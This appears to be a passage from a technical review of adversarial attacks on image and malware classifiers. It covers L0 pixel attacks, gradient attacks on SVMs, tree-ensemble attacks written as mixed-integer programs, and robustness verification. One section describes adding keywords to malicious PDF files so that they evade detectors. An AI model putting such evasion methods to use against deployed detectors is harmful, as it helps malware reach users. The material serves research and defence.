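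Combey and colleagues corrected two of the weaknesses in the original score. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to the current label, 0.49 to the target, 0.01 to a third label and 0 to the rest, JSMA gives equal weight to lowering every label except the target, although only the current label is more probable than the target. Weighted JSMA multiplies each label's derivative by that label's probability. Taylor JSMA also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by how much the pixel can still increase.

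| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with 25 changes on average. It took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples from one image, while the new versions of JSMA took 100 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore took about 54 times as long, far more than the factor of 2 to 10 that Carlini and Wagner measured, which suggests that running times depend heavily on code and hardware.

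### L0 attacks in current use

Recent L0 attacks can revise their choice of pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces *projected gradient descent onto the L0 ball* (PGD₀), which adapts the PGD attack to a limit of k changed pixels. If the projection resets a pixel to its original value, a later step can change it again.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed features with a smooth function that has a usable gradient:

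r₁²/(r₁² + σ) + r₂²/(r₂² + σ) + … , with σ = 0.001

The attack approximates the number of changed features with a sum in which a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It uses gradient descent to minimize this sum plus a loss that is zero once the label is wrong. After each step, it resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a weight c to balance the two terms.

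On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 colour values. The best competitor changed 16, took six times as long and had to start from an image that the network already misclassified. On one robust ImageNet network, the medians were 13 and 14, but σ-zero took 2.8 seconds per image and the competitor took 205. Cinà and colleagues also cite *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs attacks under the same conditions. In that benchmark, σ-zero came close to the combined best result of all the L0 attacks tested.

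Researchers who test defences usually fix the number of pixels an attack may change. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced an attack for this setting and tested it with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. The attack alternates between gradient steps on which pixels to change and gradient steps on their colours. Sparse-RS uses random search instead of gradients. It swaps some of the changed pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The current standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD, and counts an image as fooled if any of the three succeeds.

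*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two approaches in Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The attack uses the gradient, with some randomness, to propose which pixels to add and drop and which extreme colour to use, but keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. The table shows the percentage of images that networks still labelled correctly after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

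| Network | Pixels allowed | PGD₀ | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (Wang) | 20 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
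| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than running all three of the ensemble's attacks in full.

The weak results for σ-zero on CIFAR-10 conflict with those of Cinà and colleagues, who found it stronger than PGD₀, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons at a fixed budget. The two papers count changes differently. Cinà and colleagues count each changed colour value, whereas the table counts a pixel once even if all three of its colours change. An attack designed to change few colour values gains nothing from changing the other two colours of a pixel, so it is at a disadvantage when the budget counts pixels. The later tests also allowed 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, which may have helped the other attacks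 more than σ-zero.

JSMA assumes that a derivative can predict the effect of moving a pixel across its whole range. In the GRS experiments, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet networks. JSMA also accepts every change without checking the loss and cannot undo any of them. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* made GRS accept every swap without this check, 9 to 29 percentage points more images survived the attack.

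## How are support vector machines attacked?

The L-BFGS attack, FGSM and JSMA were designed for neural networks, but the same kind of search works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient. Biggio and colleagues applied it to SVMs in 2013. A positive score g(x) means that the classifier considers a file malicious, and the attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

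This is the budget form. The attacker solves it by gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient of the score and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move the input a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step lowers the score by less than a small number ε.

PGD later combined gradient steps and projection in the same way. The stopping rule that Biggio and colleagues print has its sign reversed. It ends the search when the new score minus the old one is less than ε, which is true after any step that lowers the score. The search would therefore end after the first such step, but their attack on a digit ran for 500 steps, so their code must have used a different rule.

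### Gradients for three kernels

In symbols, an SVM's score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the xᵢ are the stored training examples, called support vectors, k is the kernel, αᵢ is a positive weight, and yᵢ is 1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. The attacker gets the gradient of the score by replacing each k in the sum with its gradient. The last column of the table gives the gradient of k at x = (0.5, 0.5) for a support vector at (1, 0), with c = 1, p = 2 and γ = 1.

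| Kernel | k(x, xᵢ) | Gradient of k | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ | (1, 0) |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)^p | p(x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) xᵢ | (3, 0) |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ) | (0.61, −0.61) |

With a linear kernel, the gradients add up to the weight vector w, which is the same at every input, so the attacker never changes direction. With a polynomial kernel, the size of each support vector's contribution depends on the input x. With an RBF kernel, each contribution lies along the line between x and the support vector, so the attacker moves away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. Support vectors far from x have almost no effect.

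### Why the attacker wants a confident error

The budget form protects the attacker if the defender lowers the threshold. If the defender blocks every file that scores above −0.1 instead of 0, a malicious file at −0.01 would be caught, but one at −2 would still pass. The lower threshold would also block any legitimate files that score between −0.1 and 0.

The extra margin also helps an attacker who doesn't have the target classifier. She can train a surrogate, a classifier that imitates the target, and attack that instead. The surrogate's boundary will differ slightly from the target's, so a file that only just passes the surrogate may not pass the target.

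### The density term

Gradient descent can lower the score without changing the label. Suppose an RBF SVM has one feature, a malicious support vector at 0.4 and a legitimate one at 0.9, with equal weights, b = 0 and γ = 10. The boundary is at 0.65. An attacker who starts at 0.3 has a score of 0.88, and the slope there is 1.48, so she lowers the feature to reduce the score. When the feature reaches 0, she has moved away from both support vectors, and the score is 0.20, which is still classified as malicious.

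Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term, which rewards the attacker for being close to known legitimate examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum over n legitimate examples estimates how densely such examples are packed around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Biggio and colleagues call it the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious traffic as normal traffic to evade network monitors.

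In the one-feature example, with λ = 3 and h = 0.5, the new term adds −1.81 to the slope at 0.3. The total slope is −0.33, so the attacker now raises the feature and crosses the boundary at 0.65.

The term can also make the attack less effective. If the classifier draws a closed boundary around the malicious class, the attacker can evade it by leaving that region in any direction, and moving toward the legitimate examples may take a longer path than necessary. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) warn that the term can make the search ignore successful inputs in regions without data, especially when the distance limit is strict. If the boundary instead closes tightly around the legitimate class, the attacker has to imitate that class. They suggest training classifiers this way, because a malicious file must still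 contain a working exploit and may not be able to imitate a legitimate one closely enough. However, this may cause more false alarms.

Both papers give the wrong gradient for the version with L1 distance. Their formula multiplies each term by x − xᵢ, but the derivative of an L1 distance contains only the signs of those differences. The printed gradient still points towards the legitimate examples, but it gives too much weight to features with large differences.

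### A digit and 500 malicious PDF files

Without the density term, Biggio and colleagues' attack on a linear SVM produced an altered 3 that looked only faintly like a 7. The L1 limit of 5000/255 was enough to turn about 20 black pixels white. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The SVM was easy to fool without the term, so including it only meant that the attacker had to make extra changes.

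The PDF study was a more realistic test. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and split them at random, five times, into training and test sets of 500 files each. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could only add keywords, so the L1 distance was the number added, up to 50. They set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed. The threshold was a rough estimate, because a test set contained about 250 legitimate files and 0.5 per cent of them was about one file.

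Attacks on linear SVMs almost always succeeded after adding 5 to 10 keywords, regardless of how heavily training had penalised errors. In most cases, the attack kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized, because the gradient of a linear score is constant and the same keyword therefore lowers the score most at every step. Suppose the score is 2.8 and must fall below zero, and each /Linearized lowers it by 0.5 and each /Comment by 0.3. Six copies of /Linearized lower the score by 3.0, which is enough, while three of each lower it by only 2.4. The attack moves on to the next-best keyword only when the first reaches its cap.

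Other common choices were /OpenAction, /Root and /PageLayout, which occur mainly in legitimate files. An attacker can add such keywords without damaging the exploit, for example by inserting comments or new pages.

RBF SVMs were harder to evade than linear ones. The density term helped the attack on RBF SVMs when the attacker knew the model, but it made linear SVMs harder to evade because the search took a less direct route. Biggio and colleagues used λ = 500 and h = 10 and averaged the density term over at most 50 nearby legitimate files. With 50 files, λ/(nh) is 1, which keeps the term on a similar scale to the SVM's score.

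Attackers with a surrogate did nearly as well as those who knew the target. Each surrogate was trained on 100 files labeled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. But these files came from the study's test set, so they resembled the target's training data more closely than a real attacker's files might. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues report that the density term did not significantly improve attacks on RBF SVMs when the attacker had only a surrogate.

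### Why neural networks looked safer

The flat scores that made neural networks look safer than SVMs in the PDF study can have two sources. The networks had one hidden layer, and the derivative of their output with respect to feature i is

g(1 − g) · Σ wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ)vₖᵢ

Here g is the network's output, δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. For a file that the network classifies as malicious with high confidence, the factor g(1 − g) is close to 0. The attack rescales the gradient to length 1, so a small gradient does not shorten the step. But a full step lowers the score by less than ε, so the search ends.

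Using the score before the final sigmoid would remove only the factor g(1 − g). Hidden units can also saturate, and keyword counts as high as 100 make this likely. For example, if a keyword occurs 50 times and has a weight of 0.2 in a hidden unit, and nothing else affects the unit, the unit's input is 10 and δₖ(1 − δₖ) is about 0.00005.

The density term restarted the search because it does not depend on the network, so it still gives the attacker a direction to follow when the score is flat.

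### A single step against a multi-class linear SVM

A linear SVM for several classes often consists of one two-class SVM per label, each trained to separate that label from all the others. The classifier computes a score fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ for every label k and picks the highest. In their 2016 study of transfer, Papernot and colleagues attack it by moving the input a distance e against the weight vector of the correct label k:

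x* = x − e·wₖ/‖wₖ‖

The vector wₖ/‖wₖ‖ has length 1, so e directly sets the L2 length of the perturbation and the attack needs no search. On MNIST, attacks with e = 1.5 made five SVMs misclassify nearly all images. A comparison of different kinds of model used e = 5 instead, to match the average L1 distance of the FGSM attacks on other models.

They correctly describe the step as orthogonal to the decision boundary in one sentence, but in the next sentence and in a figure caption they describe it as orthogonal to the weight vector wₖ. A step orthogonal to wₖ would leave the score fₖ unchanged. For example, if wₖ = (3, 4), a step along (4, −3) changes the score by 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. The formula moves the input in the direction of −wₖ, which lowers fₖ as much as possible for a given L2 length.

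Lowering fₖ quickly is not the same as changing the label, which requires another label's score to overtake fₖ. For label j, the attacker has to close the gap fₖ − fⱼ, whose gradient is wₖ − wⱼ. The shortest route is therefore along −(wₖ − wⱼ), and its length is

(fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this route to the nearest wrong label, which gives the exact L2 minimum if the features can take any value.

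Suppose wₖ = (3, 1), wⱼ = (3, −1), bₖ = −2.5 and bⱼ = −1.8. At x = (0.8, 0.6), the scores are fₖ = 0.5 and fⱼ = 0. The first feature affects both scores equally, so only a change to the second feature can change which score is higher.

| Step | New input | fₖ | fⱼ | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along −wₖ until fₖ = 0 | (0.65, 0.55) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Along −wₖ until the scores are equal | (0.05, 0.35) | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.79 |
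| Along −(wₖ − wⱼ) until the scores are equal | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first step reaches the boundary of label k's own SVM but also lowers fⱼ, so the classifier still assigns label k. To change the label, Papernot and colleagues' attack moves the input more than three times the shortest distance that would change it.

Sometimes it cannot change the label at all. If the only other label had wⱼ = 2wₖ, each step would lower fⱼ twice as fast as fₖ and widen the gap between them. With just two labels trained against each other, wⱼ = −wₖ, so the two directions are the same.

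### When gradient descent fails on RBF SVMs

The parameter γ of an RBF kernel sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, so a larger γ means a narrower kernel. In the one-feature example with support vectors at 0.4 and 0.9, the boundary is at 0.65 for every γ, but the slope at the starting point of 0.3 changes sign at γ = 5.1. The attacker moves towards the boundary if γ is below that value and away from it if γ is above. With γ = 10, she would still succeed if she started at 0.37, because the slope is negative there. A random start, as in PGD, could therefore help this attack succeed.

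Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same effect on real data. They trained SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. The table shows their results for 3s and 4s. For the tests that started from 3s, the last column gives the percentage of support vectors that had a support vector from the other class within a distance of 2/√γ.

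| γ | Accuracy without attack | Success, 3 to 4 | Success, 4 to 3 | Support vectors close to the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The success rate fell from 100 per cent to almost zero while accuracy hardly changed. The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. In a spam test, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the success rate for disguising spam as legitimate mail from 41.8 to 13.3 per cent.

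Han and Rubinstein explain that a narrow kernel leaves a flat gap between the classes. Suppose a legitimate support vector is at a distance of 7 from the attacker's position. Its kernel has a slope of about 0.09 there with γ = 0.01, but less than a billionth with γ = 0.5. Han and Rubinstein propose the measure in the last column to predict whether an attack will succeed before running it. The measure followed the success rate closely for 3s and 4s, but was less reliable elsewhere. For 2s disguised as 1s at γ = 0.025, it was 100 per cent, although only 54.8 per cent of attacks succeeded.

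A low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust SVM, as Han and Rubinstein showed with a better attack. When there are more than two classes, gradient descent on the top score f₁ can also lower the second-highest score f₂, leaving their order unchanged. Han and Rubinstein's gradient-quotient attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead. For example, it avoids a step that would take the scores from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.1, because the ratio would rise from 3 to 5, even though f₁ and the difference between the scores would both fall.

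On ten-class MNIST SVMs with γ = 0.5, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24 per cent with gradient descent to 100 per cent. The average L1 change was about 18, the same as for the successful gradient-descent attacks, so many of the images on which gradient descent had failed had adversarial examples at similar distances.

The ratio works poorly when f₂ is negative. If the scores are 1 and −0.5, the ratio is −2, and the attack can lower it to −4 by raising f₁ to 2, which makes the original label more secure. Han and Rubinstein found that f₂ was always negative for their SVM trained on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where the success rate rose only from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. With two classes, f₂ = −f₁, so the ratio is always −1. The attack cannot work in that case, so it cannot show whether the two-class SVMs in the table were robust.

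*An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) reports stronger attacks on SVMs, with success rates of up to 100 per cent. It attributes these rates to solving for the perturbation accurately instead of approximating it.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested SVMs and related kernel models with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They found that well-tuned kernel models were more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks. To check for gradient masking, they used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points. SPSA can reveal a faulty gradient, but like AutoPGD it searches locally, so a flat region could stop both attacks.

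### Proofs that no attack exists

A verifier can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the label of a given input. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) introduced SAVer, the first verifier for SVMs. It gives every feature a range of possible values and calculates the range of scores that could result. If all the scores in that range have the same sign, no attack within the perturbation limit can succeed.

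For a two-class linear SVM, this test is exact. The earlier linear model has weights (4, 2, −1) and b = −1. If each feature of the input (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) can change by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 4·0.5 + 2·0.2 − 0.7 − 1 = 0.7, so no allowed change flips the label. If each feature can change by up to 0.6, within the valid range, the lowest score is 4·0.3 + 2·0 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.7, and the input that produces it, (0.3, 0, 0.9), is an adversarial example.

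For other kernels, the calculated range can be too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. A kernel SVM uses every feature once for each support vector, so these errors accumulate. SAVer reduces them by also expressing each intermediate result as a linear function of the original features plus an error term, so some repeated terms cancel.

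Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a small polynomial SVM that has two features and four support vectors. Interval arithmetic puts the score between −9.2 and 12.7, so the label might change. The second method narrows the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the score stays positive and the label cannot change.

They also tested SAVer on the first 100 MNIST test images, excluding those the SVM misclassified. For changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, about 8 grey levels, SAVer proved that an RBF SVM would keep its label for all of these images, and that a degree-9 polynomial SVM would do so for 96.7 per cent. These proofs rule out every attack within the limit, including those that gradient descent would miss. But the limit is small compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on MNIST.

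With more than two classes, SAVer can fail to prove that the label stays the same even if its range for each score is exact, because the ranges do not show which scores occur together. Suppose two labels score 3 and 2 at one permitted input and 1 and 0.5 at another. The first label scores higher at both inputs, but its range of 1 to 3 overlaps the second label's range of 0.5 to 2.

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, calculate a lower bound on the score differently, by rewriting the SVM as a small neural network. For an RBF kernel, one layer squares the differences between features and a second applies the exponential. They then replace the equations that link the layers with penalties for breaking them. The minimum of this relaxed problem is never above the true minimum score, whatever weights the penalties have,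 so they adjust the weights to make the bound as high as possible. If the true minimum is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 proves that the label is safe, but a bound of −0.2 does not. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, their method proved as many inputs safe as SAVer did for linear kernels and more for nonlinear ones.

Even an exact formula can give a wrong answer on a computer, because computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calculated the distance to the decision boundary for linear classifiers, including linear SVMs, then searched for adversarial examples closer than that and found some, though none should have existed. SAVer guards against such errors by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up.

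## How are decision trees and tree ensembles attacked without gradients?

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and gives every input in a box the same output. The score of a tree or a tree ensemble therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which sometimes stalls on an RBF SVM, cannot start on a tree ensemble.

Estimating the gradient from small changes to the input doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if a feature is at least 0.62 and −1 otherwise. An attacker at 0.5 who tries 0.501 gets the same output and learns nothing about where the threshold is. ZOO, an attack designed for neural networks, estimates gradients this way. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used it on phishing data against XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees. They averaged the model's accuracy over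 perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

The average accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as without an attack (0.981). It was 0.362 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. ZOO failed despite evaluating the model 980 times per input at each limit, compared with 150 times for Square Attack. However, the features in this dataset take only two or three values, and no real web address has a value in between. The 0.362 therefore measures the model's accuracy on altered numbers, not what a phisher could achieve.

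### The nearest leaf of a single tree

With one tree, the attacker can find the smallest perturbation exactly by checking every leaf. The tests on the path to a leaf give a range for each feature, and together these ranges form the leaf's box. To reach the box, she moves each out-of-range feature to the nearest end of its range and leaves the others unchanged. No smaller perturbation reaches that leaf under L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity, because the ranges do not depend on each other. She then picks the closest leaf with a different label.

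The table shows a tree with two features and an input at (0.2, 0.3), which falls in leaf A. A negative output gives one label and a positive output the other.

| Leaf | Range | Output | Change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ < 0.4 | −2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 ≤ x₁ < 0.65, x₂ < 0.6 | −1 | (0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | x₁ ≥ 0.65, x₂ < 0.6 | 1 | (0.45, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
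| D | x₁ ≥ 0.4, x₂ ≥ 0.6 | 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

Leaf B is nearest but has the same label as A. Of the other two, C is closer under L0 and L1, and D is closer under L2 and L-infinity. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this method for L-infinity and shows that its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes in the tree.

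In their 2016 study of transfer, Papernot and colleagues used a simpler search that does not minimise the change. It starts at the input's leaf and goes up the tree one test at a time until it finds a leaf with a different label on the other side of a test. It then changes the features whose values keep the input from reaching that leaf.

Leaves that are close together in the tree can be far apart in the input space. Suppose the first test in a tree compares x₁ with 0.5, the input has x₁ = 0.51, and every leaf on the other side has a different label. Lowering x₁ by slightly more than 0.01 would change the label. But the search starts from the bottom of the tree, so if the neighbouring leaf has a different label and requires x₂ to change by 0.6, the attack makes that larger change instead.

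The published pseudocode also contains a mistake. Its loop runs until the altered input gets a new label, but the step that alters the input comes after the loop, so the loop can never produce a new label.

On MNIST, the tree attack's average L1 change was 1.05 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for attacks on a neural network, logistic regression and an SVM. Papernot and colleagues had tuned those other attacks to make changes similar in size to one another, but the tree attack has no setting for the size of its changes, so the difference does not show that the tree was easier to fool.

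They say that, to the best of their knowledge, their method is the first attack on decision trees. But Kantchelian and colleagues had released an attack eight months earlier, in September 2015. That attack works on any number of trees, including just one, as in their paper's worked example.

Other researchers had already evaded random forests in practice. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov did this to PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF files, in part by attacking a surrogate SVM, whose gradient they could use. In early 2016, Xu, Qi and Evans used a genetic algorithm, which edits files at random and keeps modifying the variants that the classifier scores as least malicious. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest change that evades the classifier.

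### Why ensembles are harder

An ensemble's label depends on the sum of one leaf value from each tree. K trees with n leaves each allow up to n^K combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, which allows up to 16^1000 combinations. Many cannot occur because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, but too many remain to check one by one.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The proof turns each clause into a tree:

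1. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and any other value stands for "false".
2. The tree tests the clause's three variables one after another. Only one path makes the clause false. In the example, it is the path where x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false.
3. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf has the value 1.

With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13. If even one clause is false, the score is at most −13 + 12 = −1, so an input with a positive score exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The proof holds for every distance because it concerns whether any such input exists, however far away.

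A real attacker usually has examples of both labels, so she can easily find some input with a positive score, but finding the nearest one can still be hard. Suppose each tree in the proof first tests an extra feature z and outputs 1 whenever z is above 100. Setting z to 101 then always gives a positive score. But if z starts at 0, the existence of a positive input within an L-infinity distance of 1 still depends on whether the 3-SAT formula can be satisfied.

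The proof needs trees that test several features. If every tree is a stump, meaning it has only one test, each feature contributes to the score separately. The attacker can then check whether an L-infinity limit is large enough to allow an adversarial example by setting each feature to its best permitted value and adding up the results. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, credit Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) with a fast exact method for stumps.

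### The search as a mixed-integer linear program

For ordinary trees, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a general-purpose solver. The program has a predicate variable for each distinct test of the form "feature < threshold", but no variables for the feature values themselves. A predicate variable is 1 if its test is true and 0 if it is false. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the leaf is active and 0 otherwise.

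In the four-leaf tree above, let p₁ stand for x₁ < 0.4, p₂ for x₁ < 0.65 and p₃ for x₂ < 0.6, and let A, B, C and D be the leaf variables. The constraints are:

- **Predicate consistency:** p₁ ≤ p₂, because a value below 0.4 is also below 0.65.
- **One active leaf:** A + B + C + D = 1.
- **First test:** A = p₁ = 1 − (B + C + D).
- **Test of x₂:** B + C ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − D.
- **Second test of x₁:** B ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − C.
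- **Mislabel:** −2A − B + C + 2D ≥ 0.

Every input passes through the first test, so the constraint for that test is an equation. An input in leaf A never reaches the test of x₂. B, C and D are then all 0, and the constraint allows p₃ to be either 0 or 1.

Only the predicate variables have to be declared as integers. Once they are fixed, the constraints force each leaf variable to 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on. The mislabel constraint is slightly too loose because it accepts a score of exactly 0, which Kantchelian and colleagues define as negative. Replacing the 0 with a small positive number would rule out such ties.

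The objective also has to be linear, although L2 and L0 are not linear functions of the features. The solution is to calculate the cost of each interval in advance. If a feature has to move to another interval, the cheapest choice is the nearest edge, so a feature with K thresholds has at most K + 1 possible costs. For x₁, which starts at 0.2, they are:

| Interval of x₁ | p₁ | p₂ | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
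|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.65 or above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |

A weighted sum of p₁ and p₂ plus a constant reproduces each column:

- L0: 1 − p₁
- L1: 0.45 − 0.2p₁ − 0.25p₂
- Squared L2: 0.2025 − 0.04p₁ − 0.1625p₂

The objective sums these expressions over all features. Minimising the squared L2 distance gives the same perturbation as minimising the distance itself. For L-infinity, the program has an extra variable, b, which must be at least as large as the L1 expression for every feature, and the solver minimises b.

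Kantchelian and colleagues' general equations for these weights are off by one interval. They assign a distance of zero to the interval below the one that contains the original value, instead of to the one that contains it. The weights in their worked example are correct, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up. When a feature has to fall below a threshold, Kantchelian and colleagues set it 0.0001 below, because a value exactly on the threshold would still fail the test.

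An attacker can also add constraints that describe valid inputs. For example, if exactly one of K yes-or-no features must be 1, then K − 1 of the tests "feature < 0.5" must be true, so the corresponding predicate variables must add up to K − 1.

### Three trees worked through

Suppose an ensemble has three stumps, and the input is (0, 0, 0). The first stump outputs −1 if x₁ is below 3 and 3 otherwise. The second outputs −1 if x₂ is below 1 and 1 otherwise, and the third does the same with x₃. The starting score is −3.

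Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for x₁ < 3, x₂ < 1 and x₃ < 1. The leaf variables are l₁ and l₂ for the first tree, l₃ and l₄ for the second, and l₅ and l₆ for the third, with the leaf for "true" first. The constraints are:

- l₁ = p₁ = 1 − l₂
- l₃ = p₂ = 1 − l₄
- l₅ = p₃ = 1 − l₆
- −l₁ + 3l₂ − l₃ + l₄ − l₅ + l₆ ≥ 0
- p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 0 or 1, and every leaf variable is between 0 and 1.

Each feature has only one threshold, so no predicate consistency constraints are needed. Replacing the leaf variables with predicate variables turns the mislabel constraint into 5 − 4p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ ≥ 0. The objectives are:

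- L0: minimise 3 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃
- L1: minimise 5 − 3p₁ − p₂ − p₃
- L2: minimise 11 − 9p₁ − p₂ − p₃, which is the squared distance
- L-infinity: minimise b, subject to b ≥ 3 − 3p₁, b ≥ 1 − p₂ and b ≥ 1 − p₃

Changing x₂ or x₃ alone raises the score only to −1. Two solutions change the label without any unnecessary changes:

| New input | Score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
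| (3, 0, 0) | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The best perturbation under L0 changes x₁, while the other three distances favour changing x₂ and x₃.

A solver usually begins by letting the predicate variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. For L1, the best fractional solution is p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 0.5, with a distance of 1.5. No valid solution can be closer than this. The solver then picks a fractional variable, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats this in each branch. It discards a branch as soon as the branch's fractional minimum is no better than the best valid solution found so far. In this example it could stop almost at once, because the distances of valid solutions are all whole numbers and none can be below 1.5, so a valid solution at distance 2 must be the minimum.

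This search can be slow on large ensembles, but it was fast enough for Kantchelian and colleagues to compare ordinary tree ensembles with other kinds of classifier.

### A greedy search for few changes

Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a faster L0 attack, but it does not guarantee changing the fewest possible features. At each step, it changes whichever feature moves the score furthest towards the other label, and it stops when the label changes.

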